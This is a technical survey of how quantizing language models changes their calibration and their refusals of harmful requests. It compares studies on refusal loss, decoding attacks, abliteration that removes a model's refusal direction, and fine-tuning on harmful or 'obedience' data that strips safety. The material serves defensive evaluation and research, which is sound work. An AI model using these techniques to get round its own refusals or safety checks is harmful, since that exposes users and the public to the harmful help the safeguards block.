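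| Calibration data | Same decision as the original | Average change in the share called answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 74.5% | 22.7 points |
| Random questions | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| Half doubtful examples | 81.4% | 16.0 points |
| Three-quarters doubtful examples | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| Only doubtful examples | 80.8% | 16.6 points |

With Wikipedia text, a quarter of decisions changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of "answerable" on questions that had an answer moved by at least 0.33 on average, compared with 0.06 for the best recipe. A developer who checked only perplexity on Wikipedia could easily miss these changes.

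The best recipe's advantage over the next-best recipes is less certain, because one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, has a large effect on the averages. The published figures imply that, even with the best recipe, this model made the same decision as its original on only about a quarter of the questions. With that model excluded, the best recipe reached 93.6% agreement, but several others were above 92%.

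The best recipe also depended on the task. On six benchmarks where every question has an answer, the model calibrated on the mixture with three-quarters doubtful examples agreed with the original model on 81.8% of answers, compared with 83.6% for the model calibrated on random questions from the same kinds of task. NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values that needs no calibration data, did best at 86.4%.

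Yang and colleagues give a simple argument for why no single recipe should win everywhere. Let θ be the share of doubtful cases in the intended use and r their share in the calibration data. If doubtful and ordinary cases don't overlap, and the error on each case lies between 0 and 1, then

|average error in use − average error on the calibration data| ≤ |θ − r|

The bound is tightest when the calibration data has the same mix as the intended use. But it is only an upper limit on the difference, and the results don't follow it closely. On SQuAD, recipes with 0, 25, 50 and 100% doubtful examples matched the original on about 81% of decisions, and only the 75% recipe stood out. The evidence therefore supports choosing calibration data for the intended use more strongly than it supports any particular mix.

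Results with AWQ also show why calibration and fidelity to the original model need separate tests. On SQuAD, Wikipedia text gave the lowest expected calibration error (0.212), while a half-doubtful mixture gave the closest agreement with the original model (85.6%) but a calibration error of 0.250.

### Temperature scaling and flips

The most common way to repair calibration after the fact is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities:

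p = softmax(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Retuning the logit scale of a CLIP model is the same operation, with the scale acting as 1/T. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled examples.

Temperature scaling can't undo a flip, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Suppose the original model gave options A and B probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and rounding reversed them. A high temperature can lower B's probability towards 0.5, and a low one can raise it towards 1, but no temperature makes A more probable than B. At most, the lower confidence makes the system abstain instead of giving the changed answer.

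When a question has only two options, temperature scaling doesn't change how the model ranks questions by confidence. Confidence then depends only on the gap between the two scores, and dividing every gap by the temperature T leaves their order unchanged. The AUROC therefore stays the same, and for a system that only compares confidence with a threshold, changing the temperature has the same effect as changing the threshold.

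Yang and colleagues confirmed that temperature scaling repairs a quantized model's calibration but leaves its answers unchanged, so it does not restore the original model's decisions. With the best temperature for each model and benchmark, the quantized models' average ECE was 0.05 to 0.10 lower than the originals'. As in the CLIP study, this comparison favours the quantized models, because the originals were not adjusted. The team also fitted each temperature to the same questions it was tested on.

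In a separate test on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, an adaptive form of temperature scaling left agreement with the original model at 82.5% but raised the average change in margin from 0.15 to 0.24. More flexible corrections, which can treat each option differently, do change answers. One raised accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but cut agreement from 82.5% to 77.7%. These corrections are fitted to the correct answers, so they move the model away from the original wherever the original was wrong.

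Asking the same question with the answer options in different orders can reveal uncertainty that a single confidence score misses. *Bits or permutations?* averaged a model's probabilities over four orders. For the 4-bit version of the 0.6-billion-weight model, this cut ECE from 0.332 to 0.087. When the model's top answer changes with the order, averaging spreads the probability between the options and lowers the model's confidence. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can also change the answer, and in the 8-bit version it raised accuracy from 49% to 55%. But the model has to process each question four times, which uses up much of the computing time that quantization was meant to save.

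## Does rounding a finished model weaken its refusals?

Rounding can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes without making its ordinary answers worse, but the size of the effect varies widely. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found nine rounded versions of small models whose refusal rates on harmful requests were 12 to 68 percentage points lower than those of the originals, with no real loss of measured quality. Other researchers applied some of the same rounding methods to similar models and saw refusal rates change by only a few points, sometimes upwards.

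To test a model's refusals, researchers send it a fixed list of harmful requests. The share it declines is the refusal rate, and the share it complies with is called the attack success rate (ASR), even when the requests make no attempt to trick the model. Either a program searches the replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot", or a second language model judges them. The two methods can give different results, because a reply may apologise and then help anyway, or decline without using a stock phrase. Gibberish is hard for both methods to classify, because it doesn't refuse the request but doesn't help anyone do harm either.

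### Fewer refusals at the same quality

Developers may check that a rounded model still writes good answers and then skip the safety tests. Kadadekar tested this shortcut on 51 versions of six models: two from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, two from Qwen 2.5, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. Six versions are baselines, 34 use llama.cpp formats from 8 bits down to 2, and 11 use 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ.

Every version received the same 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. Kadadekar measured quality mainly by how closely answers resembled reference answers, using scores such as BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. A version counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth, Mistral 7B in the 2-bit format Q2_K, narrowly missed it.

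| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
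| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The published changes are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each version was tested on 220 harmful requests. The smallest of the nine drops would then be 27 requests.

Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model, using 36 pairs of measures. Every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. This rules out a strong relationship that holds in every model, but unrelated measures would give almost the same result. If each of six correlations were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six would have the same sign only once in 32 times. The individual cases in the table are better evidence against the shortcut.

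### Why "4-bit" predicts so little

The formats differed greatly. The next table gives each format's largest change in either direction on a separate measure, refusals as judged by a language model (Google's Gemma 3 12B).

| Format | Versions | Hidden dangers | Largest change in judged refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
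| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Developers call Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ 4-bit formats, but Q4_K_M changed judged refusals by at most 2.7 points, while the other two changed them by more than 50 in the worst cases. Extra precision may explain part of the gap, since Q4_K_M stores some matrices at 6 bits and averages nearly 5 bits per weight. It can't explain all of it, because even the 2-bit format did less damage than AWQ and GPTQ did at their worst. Bit width alone doesn't predict how a rounded model will behave, so a safety test of one 4-bit file is weak evidence about another.

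Q4_K_M isn't always safe either, since one of its six versions failed Kadadekar's overall checks. For Mistral 7B in this format, phrase matching and the judge produced refusal rates 65 points apart, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same replies depending on which method they used.

### Doubts about the largest drops

The two versions that lost the most refusals also gained more than 8 points of BERTScore. Rounding to 4 bits rarely makes a model much better, so a gain this large suggests the answers changed in form, perhaps by becoming shorter or losing a chatty opening. A change in how the software presented prompts to the model could cause both the lost refusals and the higher scores.

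In Kadadekar's set-up, a change of software could explain part of the drop in refusals. The llama.cpp versions ran through Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ versions used other software. The number of versions in each format suggests that the baselines came from the llama.cpp group. If so, the AWQ and GPTQ results combine the effect of rounding with any effect of changing software. Phi-2's results are also uncertain because Microsoft released it without training it on human feedback, so any refusals it gives probably depend heavily on the prompt's layout. Running the 16-bit originals in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ versions would show how much of the drop comes from rounding.

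Kadadekar checked Gemma's labels by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten cases changed category. This makes an error by one judge unlikely, but both judges read the same replies, so comparing their labels can't reveal a problem with the prompts. The size of the drop also depends on the measure. By Gemma's labels, no GPTQ version changed by more than 51.4 points, so the 68.2-point drop for Llama 3.2 1B was at least 16.8 points smaller on that measure.

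The smaller drops in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B came without a jump in quality, which makes them more believable, although the software problem affects them too. The study has a single author and covers no model above the 7-billion-parameter class, so it can't show how common such failures are in larger models.

### Screening by the wording of refusals

Kadadekar noticed that the versions that lost refusals also worded their remaining ones less uniformly. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) turns this into a score:

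RTSI = Σ wᵢ × φᵢ

Each φᵢ is the size of the change in one feature from the baseline, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The four features are the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly refusals are spread across openings, and the average length of a refusal. The weight wᵢ is larger for features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. For Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, the share with the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, refusals grew by 68 tokens on average, and the score was 0.43.

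With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten cases in the first table and left 23 of the 45 rounded versions in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same versions. On this data, the much simpler rule of flagging every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S or Q2_K version also catches all ten and leaves 22 unflagged. To use the index, a developer must also collect replies to harmful requests, and could have those replies judged directly instead. The index is probably most useful as an extra warning, since the wording of replies may change before the refusal rate falls much.

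### Human ratings

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found much smaller effects at 4 bits and checked some of them with human raters. They built a set of 1,067 difficult questions by keeping those that GPT-4o predicted a model would probably decline, then removing poor ones by hand. Five people with linguistics degrees rated replies from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, including an "abliterated" version whose internal signal for refusing had been removed.

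| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Safe | Unsafe | Errors such as gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 78.8% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| Abliterated, 16-bit | 58.7% | 37.0% | 1.5% |

The 4-bit version was about as safe as the original. At 2 bits, unsafe replies nearly doubled, but about half of the fall in safe replies came from errors. Counting only refusals would not have separated unsafe replies from errors.

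For a wider comparison, Kharinaev and colleagues used a language model as judge, which agreed with the human raters 92% of the time. These are the shares of replies it rated safe:

| Method | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |
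| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. On Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4 bits. These results support Kadadekar's point about bit width without depending on the same software. They also make the human ratings less reassuring, because the raters saw only the 4-bit method that did best on Llama, not QuIP# at 4 bits, which lost almost 9 points according to the judge.

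AWQ lowered Mistral's share of safe replies by only 1.7 points, but Kadadekar found a 15.9-point drop in refusals for Mistral 7B under the same method. The studies used different questions, and a safe reply need not be a refusal. Still, the gap is large enough that Kadadekar's AWQ tests are worth rerunning independently.

### Why some studies found no harm

Several studies from 2024 were more reassuring. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues found models were more vulnerable after extreme rounding but sometimes resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) better after moderate rounding. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that Hong and colleagues found moderate 4-bit rounding sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

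The kind of attack explains some of the disagreement. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models resisted transferred attacks better but direct attacks worse. A transferred attack is a prompt tuned on one model and used on another. Rounding changes the target's weights, so a prompt tuned on a similar model may work less well on it. A rounded model can therefore resist transferred attacks better and still refuse fewer plain harmful requests.

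A model may also comply with fewer harmful requests because it has become worse at following requests in general. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per benchmark.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with requests to deceive | Followed ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7% | 42.7% | 83.3% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% | 80.3% |
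| AWQ, 4-bit | 11.0% | 45.3% | 77.7% |
| Plain rounding, 4-bit | 19.0% | 53.7% | 82.3% |

AWQ reduced harmful compliance by 3.7 points, but it also reduced ordinary instruction-following by 5.7 points, so the apparent gain in safety may partly be a loss of ability. After plain 4-bit rounding, the model followed instructions almost as well as before, but its harmful compliance rose by 4.3 points. That rise amounts to 13 prompts and could be due to chance, though the 11-point rise on requests to deceive probably isn't.

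Rounding can make small models incoherent. Agnihotri and colleagues found that plain 4-bit rounding of the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model raised harmful compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 3% to 42%. They counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. Much of the increase in compliance may therefore come from replies that neither refused nor gave useful help. AWQ raised compliance by only 3.6 points in the same model.

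Results conflict even for a single small model. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety, while *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that the same model kept its refusals at 4 bits. The second study's refusal rates are multiples of ten, which suggests it used few prompts.

Kharinaev and colleagues found that the original Llama-3.1-8B and the abliterated version both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice exam about safe behaviour, but human raters found five times as many unsafe replies from the abliterated version. A model can choose the safe option on an exam and still comply with a harmful request, so a stable score on such an exam doesn't show that rounding preserved the model's refusals.

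### What changes inside the model

Earlier research found that a model's activations shift in a consistent direction when it processes a request it will refuse. Removing this refusal direction makes the model stop refusing, which is how people make abliterated models. If rounding rotated the direction, refusals might fail for the same reason.

Kadadekar measured the cosine of the angle between the refusal directions before and after AWQ and GPTQ rounding. The cosine stayed above 0.97 in every version, a turn of at most 14 degrees, and didn't distinguish the dangerous versions from the others. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, also found that the place in the model where the refusal direction arises moved after pruning but not after quantization.

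Rounding can weaken a model's refusals even if it leaves the refusal direction unchanged, because the cosine doesn't measure how far the activations move along that direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request scores above 10 along the refusal direction, and a harmful request scores 10.5. If rounding lowers every score by 10%, this request drops to 9.45 and the model complies, although the direction hasn't changed. Refusals would fail first for requests just above the threshold, just as benchmark answers with small margins flip first. A small change at the start of a reply could also alter the rest of it. Kadadekar left tests of the refusal signal's strength to later work.

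The study found more rounding error in neurons linked to safety. Kadadekar picked the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests. These neurons had 1.39 times as much error as the rest, a difference far too large to be chance. But the ratio was no higher in the versions that lost refusals, so it doesn't explain why only some failed. The extra error may not be specific to safety, because choosing neurons by the absolute size of a difference favours very active ones, which could have larger errors anyway. Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token and in its calibration didn't predict the failures either.

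### Making refusals survive small changes

Safety training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, and its effects can be fragile. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often Llama-3-8B complied with harmful requests after rounding its weights and after adding random noise to them. They then trained the model further in two stages and repeated the test.

| Change to the weights or activations | Perplexity before training | Harmful compliance before training | After 100 steps of safety training | After refinement |
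|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 9.0 | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) | 13.9 | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Strong random noise in the weights | 20.8 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

Before the extra training, rounding the weights to 4 bits nearly doubled the model's compliance with harmful requests but raised perplexity by only 9%. Random noise raised perplexity far more but weakened refusals less. In this model, then, the rise in perplexity was a poor guide to how much refusals had weakened.

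The refinement stage aims to find weights whose neighbours are also safe. It moves all the weights θ a little way in a random direction v, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the loss f on safety examples:

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

Here β sets how far the weights are shifted, and g is the gradient used for the update. Because f is measured only at the shifted weights, the method lowers the average loss in the surrounding region rather than the loss at one point. Liu and colleagues applied it to the layers where disturbing the weights harmed safety most. This took about two and a half minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the first stage.

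Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The refinement had no effect at W4A16 by this measure and lowered compliance by 2.3 points at W4A4. Applying it to all layers gave 6.7% and 14.0%, so applying it only to chosen layers helped in one setting and hurt in the other. The results are clearer evidence for strengthening refusals before rounding than for this particular method.

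### Rounding with safety in mind

Q-resafe trains the model again after rounding, but other remedies act during rounding. The most direct is to leave the weights that matter most for safety unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by how much changing it affects the loss on harmful-request data, minus a multiple of its effect on the loss on ordinary text. They add a similar score for fairness, then keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4.

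Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), which Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changes what the rounding procedure tries to preserve. It uses two reference models: the finished chat model and the pre-trained model from which the developer made it. Before rounding, the method adjusts rotations and scalings of the weights and activations to minimise

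L = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α × KL(pre-trained ‖ quantized)

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second pushes it away from the pre-trained model on the 500 tokens where the two reference models differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

To illustrate a side effect, suppose every reply opens with either a refusal or help. The chat model refuses with probability 0.9, and the pre-trained model with probability 0.2.

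| Quantized model's probability of refusing | Pull term | Push term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.83 | −0.59 |
| 0.90 (exact copy of the chat model) | 0 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 3.19 | −2.24 |

A model that refuses more often than the chat model can have a lower loss than an exact copy of the chat model. Wee and colleagues state that a version of the loss with α = 1 and the whole vocabulary is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model, but this version can also keep falling as the quantized model moves away from the pre-trained one. This may be why perplexity rose to 69,031 when they tried it. Limiting the loss to fewer tokens kept perplexity at 8.43. The method also adjusts only rotations and scalings, which limits how far the quantized model can overshoot.

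Wee and colleagues tested CAQ with both weights and activations at 4 bits. These are scores on SafetyBench:

| Model | Pre-trained | Chat model | Best earlier method | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The gain is clear only for Llama-3.1-8B, and even that may be inflated, because the score moved by one or two points between neighbouring settings and the best setting was picked on the same benchmark. That benchmark, SafetyBench, also failed to detect the abliterated model in tests by Kharinaev and colleagues. Wee and colleagues report that CAQ gave Qwen2-7B the best resistance to harmful requests, but they show this only in a chart. They calibrated on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, where the chat and pre-trained models differ mostly for reasons unrelated to refusing.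 The method adds little time, though, taking about 26 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model compared with 22 for the procedure it extends.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, address a different problem: they use rounding to restore refusals that a model lost when someone fine-tuned it. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original, safe model, which separates the activations of harmful requests from those of harmless ones with a straight boundary. They then round the fine-tuned model, choosing its scales and clipping limits layer by layer with a different loss for each kind of input:

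harmless: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

harmful: λ log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

W and h are the layer's weights and inputs, and the hats mark their rounded versions. The first loss keeps the layer's output on harmless text close to what it was before rounding. In the second, w·ĥ + b is the classifier's score, which is positive on the harmful side of the boundary, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without λ, the penalty is 3.05 at a score of −3, 0.69 at the boundary and 0.05 at +3. Rounding therefore moves harmful requests back to where the original model would have recognised and refused them. The team used 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples to build and test the classifiers, and 150 harmful and 50 harmless ones for the rounding. The procedure doesn't require examples of good refusals.

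To test it, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, one in ten of which was harmful, and then applied Q-realign at 8 bits. Accuracy here is the score on MMLU.

| Model | Harmful replies after fine-tuning | With Q-realign | Accuracy after fine-tuning | With Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
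| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

These effects are much larger than CAQ's, and Tan and colleagues measured them on actual replies. Repairing a 7-billion-weight model took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. But the models had lost their refusals through fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well the method would protect a model damaged only by rounding. Exam accuracy also wouldn't show whether the repaired models had started to refuse harmless requests.

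The repair worked less well with 4-bit weights, and 13.6% of Llama-2's replies were still harmful. Using 4-bit activations as well lowered that to 2.9%, but accuracy collapsed to 28.4% and the replies became less coherent. Tan and colleagues treat the 2.9% as meaningless because a broken model can't give much harmful help.

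## Is quantization-aware training safer than rounding a finished model?

The published evidence doesn't settle whether quantization-aware training (QAT) is safer than rounding a finished model, which is called post-training quantization (PTQ). In the main study to test both, a model made by QAT complied with harmful requests about as often as one made by PTQ. But the study tested some methods under different conditions, and it lacked the comparison needed to separate the effect of rounding from that of training.

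QAT could plausibly be either safer or less safe than rounding a finished model. Rounding can weaken a model's refusals, and QAT lets the weights adjust to the rounding, which might restore refusals along with other abilities. But QAT is also further training, which can weaken refusals too. If the training data contains few harmful requests, the loss does little to preserve the model's refusals.

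### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Training can weaken refusals without any rounding. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction datasets for one pass. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
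| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

One likely reason is that nearly every example in such a dataset shows an assistant doing what the user asked. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples gave no further improvement.

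Newer models don't always respond this way. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful replies generally increased during the first two passes over the data, then decreased. After five passes, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average than before fine-tuning. The two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start, and Qwen3-4B was safer. The effect of QAT on refusals may therefore depend on the model, the data and when training stops.

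Fine-tuning on harmful data is much more dangerous, even for newer models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 72 to 79% of harmful requests after such fine-tuning.

### The Q-resafe comparison

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested PTQ and QAT on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct. They used four methods:

- AWQ rounds the finished model without training it.
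- AQLM represents groups of weights by sums of entries from learned tables, then fine-tunes the result. The team counts it as PTQ.
- LLM-QAT trains all the weights under simulated rounding.
- QLoRA freezes the rounded weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter.

The team ran the last three methods with three kinds of data. The harmless data came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. The "obedience" data was ten examples that contained nothing toxic but trained the model to obey every instruction. The harmful data was ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The team tested the resulting models on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at 4 bits.

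| Model and method | Harmless data | Obedience data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Llama, LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Llama, QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Gemma, AQLM | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemma, LLM-QAT | 20.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemma, QLoRA | 39.4% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

Before quantization, the ASR was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. The models trained on obedience data also received a prompt telling them to be absolutely obedient, so the prompt may account for part of the rise in that column.

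Chen and colleagues conclude that QAT generally preserves more safety than PTQ if the training data is harmless. LLM-QAT had a lower attack success rate than AQLM in both models. Llama's gap of 1.6 points is only about 8 of the 520 requests and could easily be chance. Gemma's gap of 4.6 points, or about 24 requests, is more suggestive of a real difference. Since AQLM also includes fine-tuning, neither result isolates the difference between QAT and rounding alone.

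QLoRA doesn't fit the conclusion, because it had the highest ASR in both models on harmless data. But it is QAT only in a loose sense. A QLoRA layer computes

output = Q₀x + ABx

where x is the input, Q₀ the frozen, rounded weights, and A and B the adapter's two small, high-precision matrices. The adapter learns while the rounding errors are present, so it can offset some of them. But training never changes the rounded weights themselves, as it does in QAT. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) notes that people often confuse QLoRA with QAT, although QLoRA's purpose is to save memory during fine-tuning. QLoRA's high ASR may therefore reflect the harm of fine-tuning with an adapter. In *SaLoRA* (2025), adapters trained on harmless data made models less safe even without rounding.

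That leaves LLM-QAT as the only full QAT method in the study. Its developers designed it to train on text generated by the original model, using that model's probabilities as targets, which is close to quantization-aware distillation (QAD). Chen and colleagues used their own datasets and describe the method only as full-parameter fine-tuning. They probably used the answers in those datasets as targets, since ten harmful examples raised Llama's attack success rate to 71.2%, and the original model's probabilities would have favoured refusing those requests.

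### AWQ under altered sampling

In the paper's main results for Llama at 4 bits, AWQ has an ASR of 42.4% and LLM-QAT has 16.9%. The team measured the AWQ figure under a "decoding attack", which changes how the software picks each token to try to get past the model's refusals. Even the original model complied with many harmful requests under these settings, so the gap isn't good evidence that AWQ is far less safe than LLM-QAT.

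| Sampling setting | Original Llama | AWQ, 4-bit | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 7.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 30.3% | 4.5 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 38.2% | 12.1 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 16.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 35.5% | 13.0 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 17.3 |

Top-k sampling picks from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling picks from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The 42.4% was measured at top-p 0.7, where the original model already had an ASR of 25.1%, so rounding added about 17 points at that setting. The paper's text compares the 42.4% with the original model's 29.8%, which was measured at a different setting.

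A separate test of bit widths on Llama gives a much lower figure for AWQ. The other methods used the harmless data.

| Bits per weight | AWQ | LLM-QAT | AQLM | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 15.1% | 17.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 16.9% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 25.4% | 28.6% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 36.9% | 40.1% | 82.0% |

The paper doesn't state the sampling settings for the AWQ figures. If they were the same as for the other methods, AWQ was safer than LLM-QAT at 8 bits, about equally safe at 4, and slightly less safe at 3 and 2. That pattern would make sense if training weakens refusals somewhat at any precision but also repairs rounding damage, which is greater at fewer bits.

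The small differences between 8 and 4 bits also suggest that much of the harm in the other three methods came from training. Rounding to 8 bits usually changes refusals very little, yet QLoRA's ASR was already 41.7% at 8 bits. AWQ involves no training, so its ASR of 10.5% at 8 bits is surprisingly high and may mean that the sampling settings differed.

The study has other inconsistencies. After training on harmful data, LLM-QAT's ASR is 83.7% for Llama and 67.5% for Gemma in the text, but 71.2% and 52.9% in the table. The set-up section mentions ten harmless conversations from UltraChat, while a later test used one pass over a version of the dataset named for its 200,000 conversations. This difference affects how to interpret the harm, because ten conversations would allow very few training steps.

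### No control for harmless training

To find out how much of the harm comes from rounding, we need to know what the same training does at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues provide this comparison for harmful data but not for harmless data. These are Llama's ASRs after training on harmful examples:

| Method | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 16-bit | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| AQLM, 4-bit | 77.4% | 81.9% |
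| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 71.2% | 93.8% |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 85.3% | 95.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of safety. LLM-QAT was safer than AQLM after 10 examples but less safe after 100, so which method is safer depends on the data.

However, the 16-bit row may not be a proper control. Its figures for 10, 50 and 100 examples match those Qi and colleagues published two years earlier, except that the figures for 50 and 100 are swapped. The 16-bit results for obedience data also match. The team probably reused these figures, even though Qi and colleagues had used different harmful examples and a different test.

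For harmless data, the closest available control is the ASR of 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found for Llama after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca. LLM-QAT's 16.9% is almost the same, so training alone could explain it. Rounding alone could also explain it, since AWQ reached 17.4% without any training.

Both models are also old. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and the first Gemma models in early 2024. Harmless fine-tuning affected newer models less consistently, so QAT might also affect them differently.

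### Citations that reverse the finding

Some later research overstates this literature's evidence that QAT is less safe than PTQ. Al Hakim and colleagues write that Kharinaev's team and Chen's team found QAT methods "even more prone to degradation" than PTQ. But Kharinaev and colleagues tested four PTQ methods and no QAT, which they considered computationally infeasible for large models. Chen and colleagues concluded that QAT was less prone to degradation than PTQ with harmless data, although their QLoRA results give the claim some support.

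Al Hakim and colleagues also cite *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024), which mislabels AWQ as QAT. AWQ rounds a finished model, as does GPTQ, which the paper correctly labels PTQ. Chen and colleagues repeat the error in their introduction, where they say Belkhiter's team evaluated a QAT method, but they classify AWQ as PTQ in their own experiments.

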